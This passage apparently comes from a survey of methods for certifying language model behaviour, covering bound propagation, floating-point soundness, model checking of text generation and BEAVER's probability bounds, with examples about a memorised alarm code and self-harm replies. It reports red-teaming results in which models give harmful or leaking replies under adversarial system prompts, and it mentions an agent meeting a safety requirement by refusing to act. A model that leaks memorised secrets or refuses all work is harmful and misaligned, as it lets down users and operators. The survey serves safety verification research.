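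Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the new method on small attention models that recognize handwritten digits. When the images showed only zeros and ones and each pixel could change by up to 0.03, ordinary CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images, and the new method certified 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same pixel limit, CROWN certified only 0.1% and the new method 1.2%. A guarantee about a language model's next token could involve comparisons with more than 100,000 alternatives.

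In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) argues that the product of query and key, not softmax, makes attention hard to certify. If the query is fixed and only the keys and values vary, the exact worst case for one head can be calculated efficiently. If the query varies too, the problem can be NP-hard even with two tokens. Ataei's method therefore keeps the products of unknowns as variables in one large conic program, which also links attention weights to the values they multiply. Efficient solvers exist for this type of optimization problem.

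Ataei tested this on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Each token a head read could move in any direction by a small percentage of its length. The table below shows how much each method overestimated the largest output at the fifth token, as a median percentage of the output's actual range.

| Movement of each token | Intervals | CROWN | Conic method |
|---|---|---|---|
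| 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 910% | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1,530% | 64% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 9.8% |

CROWN took about 0.02 seconds or less for each of these calculations, while the conic method took a median of 22 seconds. The conic method's time rose to 115 seconds at the ninth token and 382 seconds at the thirteenth. At that rate, running the conic method on all 144 heads one after another would take about 15 hours for the thirteenth token of one prompt.

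A verifier can also tighten a loose bound by splitting the range of inputs and analyzing each part separately. In the two-position example, halving the first score's interval narrows the interval method's result from [1.61, 1.85] to [1.63, 1.83]. Ataei split inputs this way, using up to 24 conic calculations per head, and reduced the median gap between the certificate and the worst input found from 8.7% to 2.0% when tokens could move by 1%. But halving the intervals of only 20 scores produces about a million parts.

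### From one head to a whole model

Ataei's certificates cover individual heads, and the classifiers in the other studies choose between two labels or among ten digits. None of these results bounds the next-token probabilities of a complete chatbot. Chaining certificates from layer to layer would again make the bounds grow looser, a problem Ataei traces to analyzing each operation separately. For example, suppose the 768 numbers GPT-2 small uses for each token can move by a total distance of at most 1. Any one of the squared changes can reach 1, so adding their separate maximums gives 768, even though the squared changes can never add up to more than 1. For the curved part of what GPT-2's blocks calculate, Ataei estimated that treating operations separately overestimates the maximum by a median factor of 140. The actual looseness of CROWN's bounds closely followed these estimates.

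For the alarm code 482913, any uncertainty left in the final scores passes through one more softmax, which can magnify it. Suppose the token 482 has a probability of one in a million when every final score is at the midpoint of its interval. The largest probability the intervals allow is 2.7 in a million if they all have width 1, 0.015% at width 5, 2.2% at width 10, and 55% at width 14. A certificate that caps the disclosure probability at one in a million therefore needs very tight bounds or a true probability far below the cap.

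### Why a small region is not every request

Even a perfect method would prove a property only for the set of inputs it was given. In most of this work, that set consists of small balls around the embeddings of one sentence. An operator would want to cover every way of asking for help with self-harm, which such balls describe poorly.

Words are separate points in embedding space, and the points between them correspond to no text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word may contain few meaningful words. If it contains only the original word, the theorem covers just one real prompt, which a single forward pass could have checked.

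Making the ball larger doesn't solve the problem. The number of tokens is fixed, so a paraphrase with one extra token lies outside the ball whatever its radius. Requests that use a euphemism, another language or several messages may share almost nothing with the original embeddings. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings, so a ball large enough to contain many dangerous requests might also contain a nurse's harmless question. Certified radii also shrink as more words vary. In the three-layer Yelp models of Shi and colleagues, the average fell from 0.072 for one word to 0.035 for two. Huang and colleagues left out experiments with more than three positions because the radii would have been too small to compare the methods.

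Robustness also does not guarantee refusal. A robustness proof shows that the model makes the same decision throughout a region around the original request. If the model begins to help with that request, the proof shows that it begins to help with every other request in the region. These methods analyze a single forward pass, so their proofs do not cover the tokens after the first.

Regions based on actual language are more promising. For BERT-tiny, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* built regions from sets of five paraphrases, which revealed a difference between two attention heads that looked identical when the region was a plain ball. Ataei shows that lists of permitted tokens are manageable for a single head. Ten candidates at each of 20 positions give 10²⁰ possible prompts, but the exact worst case for one position's output depends on only about 2,000 scores, each for one pair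 of candidates. This is because each token can be chosen independently of the others. From the second layer on, each head's inputs mix information from several positions, so the shortcut no longer applies.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The theorems behind these methods usually describe a network that calculates with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, working from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded back to 2⁵³, while subtracting first gives 1. The processors that run language models calculate parts of a long sum in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs.

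Rounding can make a verifier's upper bound slightly too small. In a preliminary run with small artificial heads, Ataei found 230 cases out of 60,154 in which the solver's supposed upper bound was below a value the optimization problem could reach. The errors were at most 0.00066, but even an error that small makes the bound invalid. Ataei fixed this with a correction that remains valid when the solver's answer is inexact, plus an allowance for rounding. Interval methods can avoid the problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that verifiers without such precautions offer no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

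A correctly rounded bound may still fail to cover the deployed model. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which concerns the program that runs. They built networks whose behaviour depends on details of the computer system, such as numerical precision or the order of calculations. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks correctly. Doing the proof in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would still be a proof about the real-number network and not the program that runs.

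The networks in this experiment were malicious by design, so the results don't show that honest training produces such large differences. For an ordinary model, a bound of 0.03 against a limit of 0.05 probably leaves enough room for rounding, but the operator would have to prove that too, for every order of calculation the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues argue that this is considerably harder than verifying the real-number network. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding errors are easier to bound. The question is still open, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is one example of new work on it. Meanwhile, a careful certificate would name the number format, software and hardware it covers, or state that it applies only to the real-number network.

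### Inspecting the structure of the graph

Structural checks search a stored model for patterns that often cause trouble, much as a code checker looks for possible divisions by zero. They don't try to bound the model's output. *Static Vulnerability Analysis of Neural Network Computational Graphs* (Harishankar, 2026) describes one such tool, CGVulnScan, which reads model files in two standard formats and needs neither training data nor a forward pass.

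One of the tool's numerical checks looks for softmax calculations that don't subtract the largest score before taking exponentials. With scores of 100 and 99, the exponentials are too large for single precision, and the calculation fails. Subtracting 100 from both scores avoids the overflow without changing the correct weights. The check works only if the file lists the steps of softmax separately. If softmax appears as a single operation, the tool can't determine how the software carries it out.

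Its privacy checks are much more speculative. They add risk points for skip connections near the end of the network, which carry numbers past one or more operations, because earlier research linked such connections to attacks that reconstruct training data. They also flag outputs that change a lot when the input changes slightly. Harishankar set the thresholds by hand, hasn't compared the privacy flags with real attacks, and calls them hypotheses until someone does.

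Harishankar tested CGVulnScan on three image classifiers, and it took about 2.6 seconds per model. It raised 17 flags for ResNet-50, 47 for MobileNetV2 and 180 for EfficientNetV2-S. The success rates of standard attacks rose in the same order, at 24.1%, 71.3% and 87.6%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and larger graphs naturally produce more flags. The tool also multiplies the layers' sensitivity limits to obtain a limit for the whole network. For EfficientNetV2-S the result was about 10¹⁰⁸, an extreme case of slack growing with depth. Harishankar considers the approach suitable for screening models before deployment but not for certification, and hasn't yet extended it to transformers.

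A structural check could establish some exact facts about a language model, such as whether its stored graph matches the published architecture operation by operation, or whether it contains conditional branches. Someone who can edit a stored graph can insert logic that training never produced, and comparing the graph with the expected architecture may expose it.

A code that the model learned in training leaves no such trace. The two models in the noninterference example, one trained with the code 482913 and the other with 770526, have the same operations, connections and table sizes, and differ only in the values of their weights. A check of structure alone must therefore produce the same report for both, and for a model with the same structure that never saw any code. The privacy rule about skip connections wouldn't help either, because standard transformers have these connections in every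 layer, whatever they have memorized.

CGVulnScan uses some summaries of the weights, such as how strongly a table of weights can amplify its input. Those summaries may differ slightly between the two models, but ordinary training also changes them, and no known value indicates a six-digit code. Structural checks cannot detect refusal either. Safety training normally changes a model's weights but not its graph, so a model that refuses every request for help with self-harm can have the same structure as one that refuses none.

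## Model checking a reduced model of text generation

Bound propagation analyzes one forward pass, but a model needs at least two passes to print 482913 if the code is two tokens, and it may need hundreds to write a harmful reply. Model checking applies to systems that move from state to state over time. A program called a model checker takes a mathematical description of the states and moves and computes whether a requirement holds on every possible path. A language model has far too many paths for this, so researchers check a smaller stand-in called a reduced model. A proof about the reduced model may or may not carry over to the language model, depending on what the reduction left out.

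### Text generation as a Markov chain

A discrete-time Markov chain has a finite set of states, a starting state and, for each state, a list of next-state probabilities that add up to one. Labels mark the states that have a property of interest. The next state depends only on the current one.

Text generation fits this description if each state is the whole text so far. The prompt is the starting state, and each possible next token leads to a new state with the probability the model assigns to that token. For one prompt and a fixed length limit, the chain is a finite tree. The operator can label each state "code" if its text contains 482913, and "flagged" if a classifier flags its text.

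Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a notation for requirements on such chains. The requirement that the model reveals the code with probability at most one in a million is

P≤0.000001(F code),

where F means "at some point in the future". The operator G means "always", and U means "until". For the self-harm request, the operator could require

P≥0.99(¬flagged U helpline),

which means that with probability at least 99% the reply names a crisis line and contains nothing flagged before that point. It doesn't restrict what comes after the crisis line, so the operator would need a separate limit on flagged text anywhere in the reply.

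A query that sets no limit on the probability returns the probability itself. The model checker computes it on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, contrasts this with simulation, which estimates the probability from sampled paths.

On a tree, the calculation starts at the ends and works backwards. In the earlier example, the model opened its reply with 482 with probability 0.02, and 913 followed with probability 0.6. Suppose it can also open with "It's", with probability 0.3, and that 482 then follows with probability 0.01 and 913 after that with probability 0.6. Every state that contains the full code gets the value 1. The states "482" and "It's 482" get 0.6, and "It's" gets 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. If no other route leads to the code within three tokens, the answer to the query is the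 value of the starting state, 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.006 = 0.0138.

### How LLMCHECKER builds its chain

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this method to language models with a tool called LLMCHECKER. The user supplies a starting text, a length *L*, a PCTL query and a measure that turns any text into a whole number, such as a count of gendered words or a score for similarity to a protected phrase.

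At each state, the tool sorts the possible next tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept *k* tokens. Each kept token leads to a new state, which the tool labels with the measure of its text. A single terminal state receives the probability of all the discarded tokens and carries a placeholder label, because it stands for many different texts. The tool repeats this for *L* tokens and passes the chain to Storm, a general-purpose model checker that Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*.

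The method relies on a few tokens holding most of the probability. On 153 sample prompts, the three most likely tokens held more than 90% of the probability on average in Google's Gemma models, while Llama 2 7B needed more tokens to reach 90%. The chains still grow quickly. A 20-token tree has about a million leaves with two branches at every state, and about 3.5 billion with three.

Gross and colleagues therefore used short texts, mostly of five tokens or fewer. Some of their results were:

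| Model and query | α, *k*, *L* | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, male-leaning text after "The player won because" | 0.8, 15, 5 | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| Llama 2 7B, same query | 0.8, 15, 5 | 188,108 | 0.0003 |
| Gemma-2B, same query | 0.8, 15, 5 | 16,913 | 0.0020 |
| Gemma-2B, close copy of the novel after the first words of *Lolita* | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,843 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-7B, same query | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,823 | 0.33 |

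For five tokens generated by Mistral-7B after one prompt, building the description of the chain took 6.4 hours and checking it took another seven. The copying checks took about two minutes or less. An operator could check for the alarm code the same way, by replacing the novel's text with 482913.

### What a result of zero leaves out

Gross and colleagues write that a reachability probability of zero verifies the absence of bias in the bounded process. That is correct for the reduced chain, but the language model can still generate the tokens that the reduction discarded.

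Suppose the model in the alarm code example opens with "I" with probability 0.62, "It's" with probability 0.30, and 482 with probability 0.02. At α = 0.9, the tool keeps only "I" and "It's", because their probabilities already add up to 0.92. If it also drops 482 after "It's", where that token has probability 0.01, no state in the reduced chain contains the code. The query then returns zero, although the true probability is 0.0138.

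The losses also multiply. If every step keeps at least a share α of the probability, all the kept texts of length *L* together hold at least α^*L*. The guaranteed shares are:

| α | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.2% | 0.00000002% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

With α = 0.9 and 20 tokens, a result of zero may therefore leave 88% of the probability unexamined. This share could be higher if the cap *k* stops the tool before it reaches α.

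For "ever" queries like these, the reduced chain under-approximates the model, so its result is a lower bound on the true probability. In one of LLMCHECKER's comparisons on Gemma-2B, the five-token run in the first row of results above gave 0.0020 for male-leaning text, while a two-token run with α = 0.9 and practically no cap gave 0.005. The chance of reaching such text within five tokens can't be smaller than the chance within two, so the five-token result was too low by a factor of at least 2.5.

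A lower bound can prove a violation. Gemma-7B's bound of 0.33 means that the model closely copies the novel's opening at least 33% of the time, whatever the discarded tokens would have produced. We can't conclude that Gemma-7B copies more often than Gemma-2B, because Gemma-2B's chain may have discarded up to 41% of the probability. Its true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 47%, or higher if the cap applied and more was discarded.

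### Adding the leftover probability back

The missing upper bound requires only one more query on the same chain. The operator labels the terminal state as if every text in it contained the code, and asks for

P(F (code or leftover)).

This treats every discarded continuation as a disclosure, so the true probability can't be higher. In the alarm code example, the first step keeps 92%. If the next two steps keep exactly 90% each, the kept texts hold 0.92 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 74.5% of the probability. The sound bounds on the disclosure probability are then 0 and 25.5%, and the true value of 1.38% lies between them.

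Model checkers for very large or infinite systems already work this way. *STAMINA* (2019) describes a tool that replaces all unexplored states of an infinite chain with one absorbing state, which the chain can never leave. The probability of reaching that state is the gap between the tool's lower and upper bounds. The tool can then explore states it had ignored as too unlikely and recalculate the bounds. *Introducing Divergence for Infinite Probabilistic Models* (2023) likewise gives an algorithm that returns an interval for a class of infinite chains.

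The correction makes the method sound, but it also makes a limit of one in a million very hard to prove. Over 20 tokens, the tool could discard only about one part in 20 million of the probability at each step, so it might have to keep so many tokens that the tree becomes too large to check. Search methods with sound bounds are designed to focus computation on the branches that matter most.

The placeholder label matters even more for "always" queries. Gross and colleagues measured the probability that a ten-token text would stay above a readability score throughout, with α = 0.6 and *k* = 3. The result was 0.0158 for Gemma-2B and 0.0000 for Llama 2 7B, and they concluded that Gemma-2B was slightly more readable. But these settings guarantee only that at least 0.6% of the probability stays on kept text. If the placeholder counts as unreadable, the results may be near zero because almost all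 the probability went into terminal states.

The discarded tokens matter unless the deployed service also uses truncated sampling with the same α and *k*, in which case their probability in use is exactly zero. A chain that followed the same rule and rescaled the remaining probabilities would then describe the service exactly, up to length *L*. Gross and colleagues considered rescaling but kept the original probabilities to stay close to the model.

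### Harmful branches behind a refusal

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, used the same kind of tree to study refusals. They gave four open models 100 harmful requests from a public test set. None of the models gave a harmful answer when it took the most likely token at every step. The researchers then built trees of eight tokens with at most two branches per state, and a language model judged the text at the end of each branch. These trees did contain harmful branches, with a probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

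These trees used α = 0.99, which would guarantee that they cover 92% of the probability over eight tokens, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails wherever the two most likely tokens have a combined probability below 99%. Their results are therefore lower bounds on how often the judge would flag an eight-token opening. They don't bound how often finished replies are harmful, because later text can change the verdict in either direction.

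The tree's results do correlate with how often finished replies are harmful. The researchers sampled 100 completions for each of 540 adversarial prompts per model and had a different classifier judge them. The rank correlation between the tree's result and the rate of harmful completions was between 0.53 and 0.73. This correlation is strong enough to help a tester decide which prompts to examine first, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular prompt.

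### Language models that choose actions

The reduction can be exact when the model chooses from a short list of actions instead of writing free text. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) tested five small open models this way in three simulated tasks. Each task was a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with a choice of actions in each state. In the taxi task, for example, the state includes the taxi's position and remaining fuel, and the actions include driving up, down, left or right.

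For every state that the language model's choices can lead to, the tool describes the state in a prompt, runs the model, and reads an action from the reply. Once each state has a fixed action, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, and Storm calculates the probability of a bad outcome. The researchers fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply.

In the taxi task, three of the five models ran out of fuel with probability 1. In Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, four models fell in with probabilities between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional network trained on the task by trial and error. The fifth model, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but its chain had only four states, and any route to the goal passes through at least seven squares. It met the safety requirement by never getting near the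 goal, as a chatbot could by refusing every message.

These chains are complete within the simulation, so the proof covers every prompt that can arise there, although there were at most 691 in the runs that finished. The proof applies to a specific combination of model, seed, prompt wording and the software that reads the replies. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B never ran out of fuel, but two of its actions were invalid, and the tool can replace invalid actions with a default. A different seed or a longer prompt that included the task's history could change the result. The result carries over to the real environment only if the simulation matches it.

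Gross later removed the language model from the system being verified. Two language models wrote the weights of small neural networks directly, and Storm checked the resulting decisions. All 18 networks in the main experiment achieved the best possible probability of success. In a separate test with a requirement about fuel reserves, a language model edited one network to agree more closely with a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network stopped meeting the requirement. A further edit based on the model checker's feedback fixed this. The certificate covers only the small network, not the language model that wrote it, and would be valid however the network was written.

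### Chains learned from hidden states

Other researchers build small chains from a model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates between input and output. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents a general version of this method. Llama 7B produces 131,072 of these numbers for each token. LUNA compresses them to a few dimensions, divides the compressed space into regions, and treats each region as one state. It then counts how often the model moves from one region to another while processing many texts.

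Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) report in *ReGA* that *LUNA* needed from hundreds to millions of states to work well. Their method uses only the directions in the hidden states that best separate safe from harmful examples. Given a random harmful prompt and a random safe one, it ranked the harmful one higher 97.5% of the time. For whole conversations, the figure was 98.5%. These are good results for a detector, but they measure how well the chain sorts examples and don't bound the model's behaviour.

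A learned chain only resembles the model, because texts in the same region can have very different continuations. Suppose that 10,000 recorded texts pass through one region. In 100 of them, the model has just written 482, and 913 follows with probability 60%. In the others, the code never follows. The counts would give the region about a 0.6% chance of leading to the code, which is a hundred times too low for the 100 texts and too high for the rest. The result for the whole chain could therefore be too high or too low.

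More data reduces the error in the counts but not the error from grouping. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn chains from the recorded behaviour of AI agents and use them to warn of unsafe actions. They define a learned chain as accurate if

Pr(|*P*(learned) − *P*(true)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where *P* is the probability of meeting the requirement, ε the permitted error and δ the chance of an unlucky sample. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they calculate that between 185 and about 100,000 recordings are necessary, depending on the task and the form of the guarantee. They used 30 per task. The monitor was still useful, since prompting a household agent to reconsider risky steps cut its unsafe outcomes from 41% to 14%. But an error of 0.1 is 100,000 times larger than a limit of one in a million, and the guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of states.

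Statistical tests can detect some errors of that kind. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains to agents' recorded steps and checks whether the state before the current one helps to predict the next, which it shouldn't in a Markov chain. It also compares how long real runs and the fitted chain take to succeed. These tests can give good reason to reject a chain, but they can't rule out a rare text that behaves differently from the rest of its group.

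An assumption about the states can also determine the result in advance. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats refusal as an absorbing state, so a chain that has produced a refusal can never move on to harmful text. Its theoretical guarantee depends on this assumption. A real model can write "I'm sorry" and then continue with any text it gives a positive probability, so the assumption would need its own proof.

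### Grouping states without losing soundness

States can be grouped soundly if the reduced model keeps a range of probabilities instead of an average. In the example of the 10,000 texts, the chance of moving on to the code would range from 0 to 0.6. The model checker treats the exact value as a choice and calculates the result for the worst choices. The reduced model then over-approximates the original, so any upper bound proved for it also holds for the original.

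If the bound is too high, the cause may be a real violation or a grouping that is too coarse. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes how to distinguish the two. The checker produces a counterexample, a part of the reduced model that breaks the limit, and tests whether the original system can behave that way. If it can't, the method splits the groups responsible and repeats the check.

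For a language model, the range would have to cover every text in the group, including texts that nobody recorded. Bound propagation could supply such ranges in principle, but its bounds are still very loose for complete models, and the looseness compounds over a long reply. If a group has a worst-case probability of 0.6 of leading to the code, and a reply can pass through it five times, the upper bound on the probability of reaching the code is already 99%. A circuit extracted from a network is another reduced model, and it too needs a proved limit on its disagreement with the original.

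## Bounding the probability of a bad response to one prompt

A tree of possible replies gives a sound upper bound on the chance of a violation if every unexplored branch is counted as a violation. LLMCHECKER extends every branch it keeps to full length, however unlikely the branch is. Wadhwa and colleagues built BEAVER to spend each forward pass on the most likely text that is still undecided. BEAVER verifies one prompt at a time. It also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through an ordinary API. The November 2026 version of the BEAVER paper tests different models and reports different figures from earlier versions.

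### How the search works

BEAVER stores the replies it has explored in a token trie, a tree in which replies with the same beginning share a path. Each node holds a partial or finished reply and its probability. The leaves make up the frontier. Some are replies that the oracle has accepted or rejected, and the others are unresolved.

The search starts from an empty reply with probability 1. At each step, BEAVER picks the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. If this leaf is a finished reply, the oracle checks it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs one forward pass and adds a leaf for each possible next token. When the specification is a safety property, the oracle can also check unfinished replies, and BEAVER never extends a rejected one.

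Let *C* be the set of accepted replies, *U* the set of unresolved leaves, and μ(*s*) the probability of text *s*. The probability that the model complies with the specification then lies between

lower bound = Σ μ(*s*) over all *s* in *C*

and

upper bound = lower bound + Σ μ(*s*) over all *s* in *U* + *D*.

The term *D* covers branches that BEAVER discards to save time. In the main experiments, BEAVER kept at most the 500 most likely tokens at each step, or fewer if those made up 99% of the probability, and at most 10,000 unresolved leaves. Because *D* counts towards the upper bound, discarding branches loosens the bounds but keeps them valid.

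A forward pass by itself changes neither bound, since it only divides a leaf's probability among its continuations. Accepting a reply raises the lower bound, and rejecting one lowers the upper bound. Both bounds are valid after every step, so the operator can stop the search at any time.

Suppose a user asks for the alarm code. The first token of the model's reply is "Sorry" with probability 0.90, "482" with probability 0.04, and some other token with probability 0.06. The oracle rejects any text that contains 482913. To keep the tree small, suppose that no text outside the table below has a probability above 0.005.

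| Step | Text with the highest probability | What BEAVER does | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty reply (1.00) | Forward pass: "Sorry" 0.90, 482 0.04, others 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" (0.90) | Forward pass: reply ends 0.855, others 0.045 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "Sorry", finished (0.855) | Oracle accepts | 0.855 | 1 |
| 4 | 482 (0.04) | Forward pass: 913 follows 0.025, reply ends 0.010, others 0.005; oracle rejects 482913 | 0.855 | 0.975 |
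| 5 | 482, finished (0.010) | Oracle accepts | 0.865 | 0.975 |

The accepted replies now have a total probability of 0.865, the rejected text has 0.025, and the unresolved texts have 0.11. The model therefore complies with probability between 0.865 and 0.975, and reveals the code with probability between 0.025 and 0.135. Computing these bounds took three forward passes. The oracle checks only for all six digits, so it accepts "482", which gives away half the code.

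### Tolerance and the order of the search

BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when it has used up its budget of forward passes. The tolerance applies to each leaf separately, so the total probability of the unresolved leaves can still be large. In the example, a tolerance of 0.005 left a total of 0.11 unresolved.

Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes. If an unfinished text has a probability above ε, so do all its beginnings, because each additional token multiplies the probability by at most one. If a search never expands that text, the text or one of its beginnings remains an unresolved leaf above ε, so every search must expand all such texts. BEAVER expands only these texts, because once its likeliest leaf has a probability of ε or less, no continuation of the remaining leaves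 can exceed ε.

The theorem covers searches that start with an empty tree, expand one text per forward pass, and judge only finished replies. Judging unfinished replies can further reduce the number of forward passes. In the example, it avoided the forward pass that would have followed 482913.

The tolerance ε also limits how many forward passes BEAVER needs. The probabilities of all texts of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can have a probability above ε. With replies of up to 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes. In experiments with these settings, it needed an average of 1,139 on one task and 538 on another.

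The search rule that reaches a given tolerance fastest may not be the fastest at deciding whether a prompt is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried a rule that favours branches near violations already found. With this rule, they proved 73 of one model's programming prompts safe instead of 54, but used 30% more forward passes.

### Results for five models

The main experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request from a published benchmark with an adversarial system prompt, so the results don't describe ordinary use. In the secure-code task, the model continued a program from just before a line that the benchmark labels insecure, and the oracle used fixed rules to detect insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model completed a sentence, and the oracle rejected the reply if a classifier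 called Detoxify scored any prefix of it at 0.5 or more for toxicity. Replies were limited to 32 tokens in these two tasks and 16 in the third, which concerned email addresses.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound on compliance is below 0.9, safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and open otherwise. A prompt could therefore count as safe even if the model revealed the alarm code in 9% of its replies to it.

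| Model | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The toxicity task is closer than the secure-code task to the self-harm specification, because a classifier judges every prefix of the reply. Models differ widely on the toxicity task, and a model's result on one task does not reliably predict its result on the other. Qwen3-4B had by far the fewest risky toxicity prompts, but nearly as many risky secure-code prompts as Gemma-3-12B. BEAVER reached no verdict on 40% to 54% of the secure-code prompts.

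Verifying a prompt took about two minutes in both tasks, with 32 prompts running at once. All 300 prompts of a task took less than 25 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor, or on two processors for the largest model. In the toxicity task, the classifier took 73% of the time because BEAVER calls it for every node, and the finished trees had about 3,400 nodes on average. An oracle for self-harm replies would probably have to be a much larger model, so this step would take far more compute.

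BEAVER's calculation uses no random sampling, but the software that served the models returned slightly different probabilities between runs. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, between three and six of the 300 verdicts changed. The bounds are therefore sound for the probabilities the server returned, but the verdict on a prompt very close to a threshold can change between runs.

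### Comparison with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws complete replies at random and adds the exact probability of each new reply to the accepted or rejected total. Its bounds are also sound, but a repeated reply doesn't tighten them. If a reply commits a violation at its fifth token, this verifier adds only that reply's probability to the rejected total, while BEAVER adds the probability of every reply that starts with the same five tokens.

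With the same maximum budget, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as the sampling verifier did, using less than a quarter of the forward passes. For Gemma-3-12B, it proved that the probability of toxic text was at least 68% on average, while the sampling verifier proved only 5%. The advantage was much smaller for secure code, where BEAVER found 1.2 times as many risky prompts. For the short replies in the email task, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed about 13 times as many forward passes.

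Despite the factor of 7.6, a simple statistical test could identify many of the risky prompts with a few samples. The sampling verifier uses only the exact probabilities of the replies it has seen and ignores how often violations appear, which is what a statistical test would measure. If a tester draws five replies and all five are toxic, a true rate of 10% or less would produce that result at most once in 100,000 times. BEAVER's advantage over such a test is that its verdict is not subject to sampling error.

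### Leaked email addresses

Of these experiments, the email task most resembles the alarm code. The addresses come from a collection of more than 600,000 emails by employees of Enron, the failed energy company. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) matched addresses in the collection with their owners' names, but left out Enron's own addresses because a model can easily guess them from the pattern first name, dot, last name. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) obtained 3,294 pairs of names and addresses with the same procedure, and *DecodingTrust* (2023) used 3,294 samples to test whether models would complete them.

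Wadhwa and colleagues chose 50 people from this data as targets. Each request listed five other people and their addresses, all from the target's email domain, then named the target and asked for only the target's address. They paired each request with 200 variants of an adversarial system prompt and drew 300 of the resulting 10,000 prompts. The oracle rejected a finished reply if it contained any of the 3,294 addresses. The tolerance was 0.01 and the budget was 500 forward passes.

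| Model | Average probability of giving a listed address | Risky / safe / open | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% to 48.7% | 153 / 147 / 0 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4% to 47.3% | 145 / 151 / 4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7% to 53.0% | 162 / 86 / 52 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4% to 53.4% | 157 / 124 / 19 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7% to 49.0% | 151 / 133 / 16 | 14.8 |

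These bounds are very tight for a few seconds of computation per prompt. They also show that the leaks are concentrated in certain prompts. Each of Qwen3-4B's safe prompts has a leak probability of at most 10%, so its 153 risky prompts must average at least 85%.

But the experiment doesn't show that the models remembered the addresses. Five addresses from one company can reveal how that company forms addresses from names, which is why the 2022 study excluded Enron's own addresses. The oracle also rejects any address on the list, not only the target's, so copying a listed example from the prompt would count as a leak. Larger models usually memorize more, so the five models' similar results are consistent with guessing and copying. Running the same prompts on a reference model that never saw the Enron emails would help separate memory from guesswork.

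A random six-digit code is a better subject for this test because the model can't infer it from patterns in the prompt. A guess would be right once in a million times, so if BEAVER proved that a model gives the correct code, say 482913, with a probability of at least 10%, the model would almost certainly have learned it in training.

### The probability of one exact string

The operator can calculate the probability of one particular reply without a search. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single forward pass over the prompt followed by the string gives the probability of each token in the string, and the product of these is the string's exact probability. The operator could check 482913 as an immediate reply to thousands of prompts this way. The operator needs a search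 only to include replies such as "The code is 482913", or versions of the code with spaces or hyphens.

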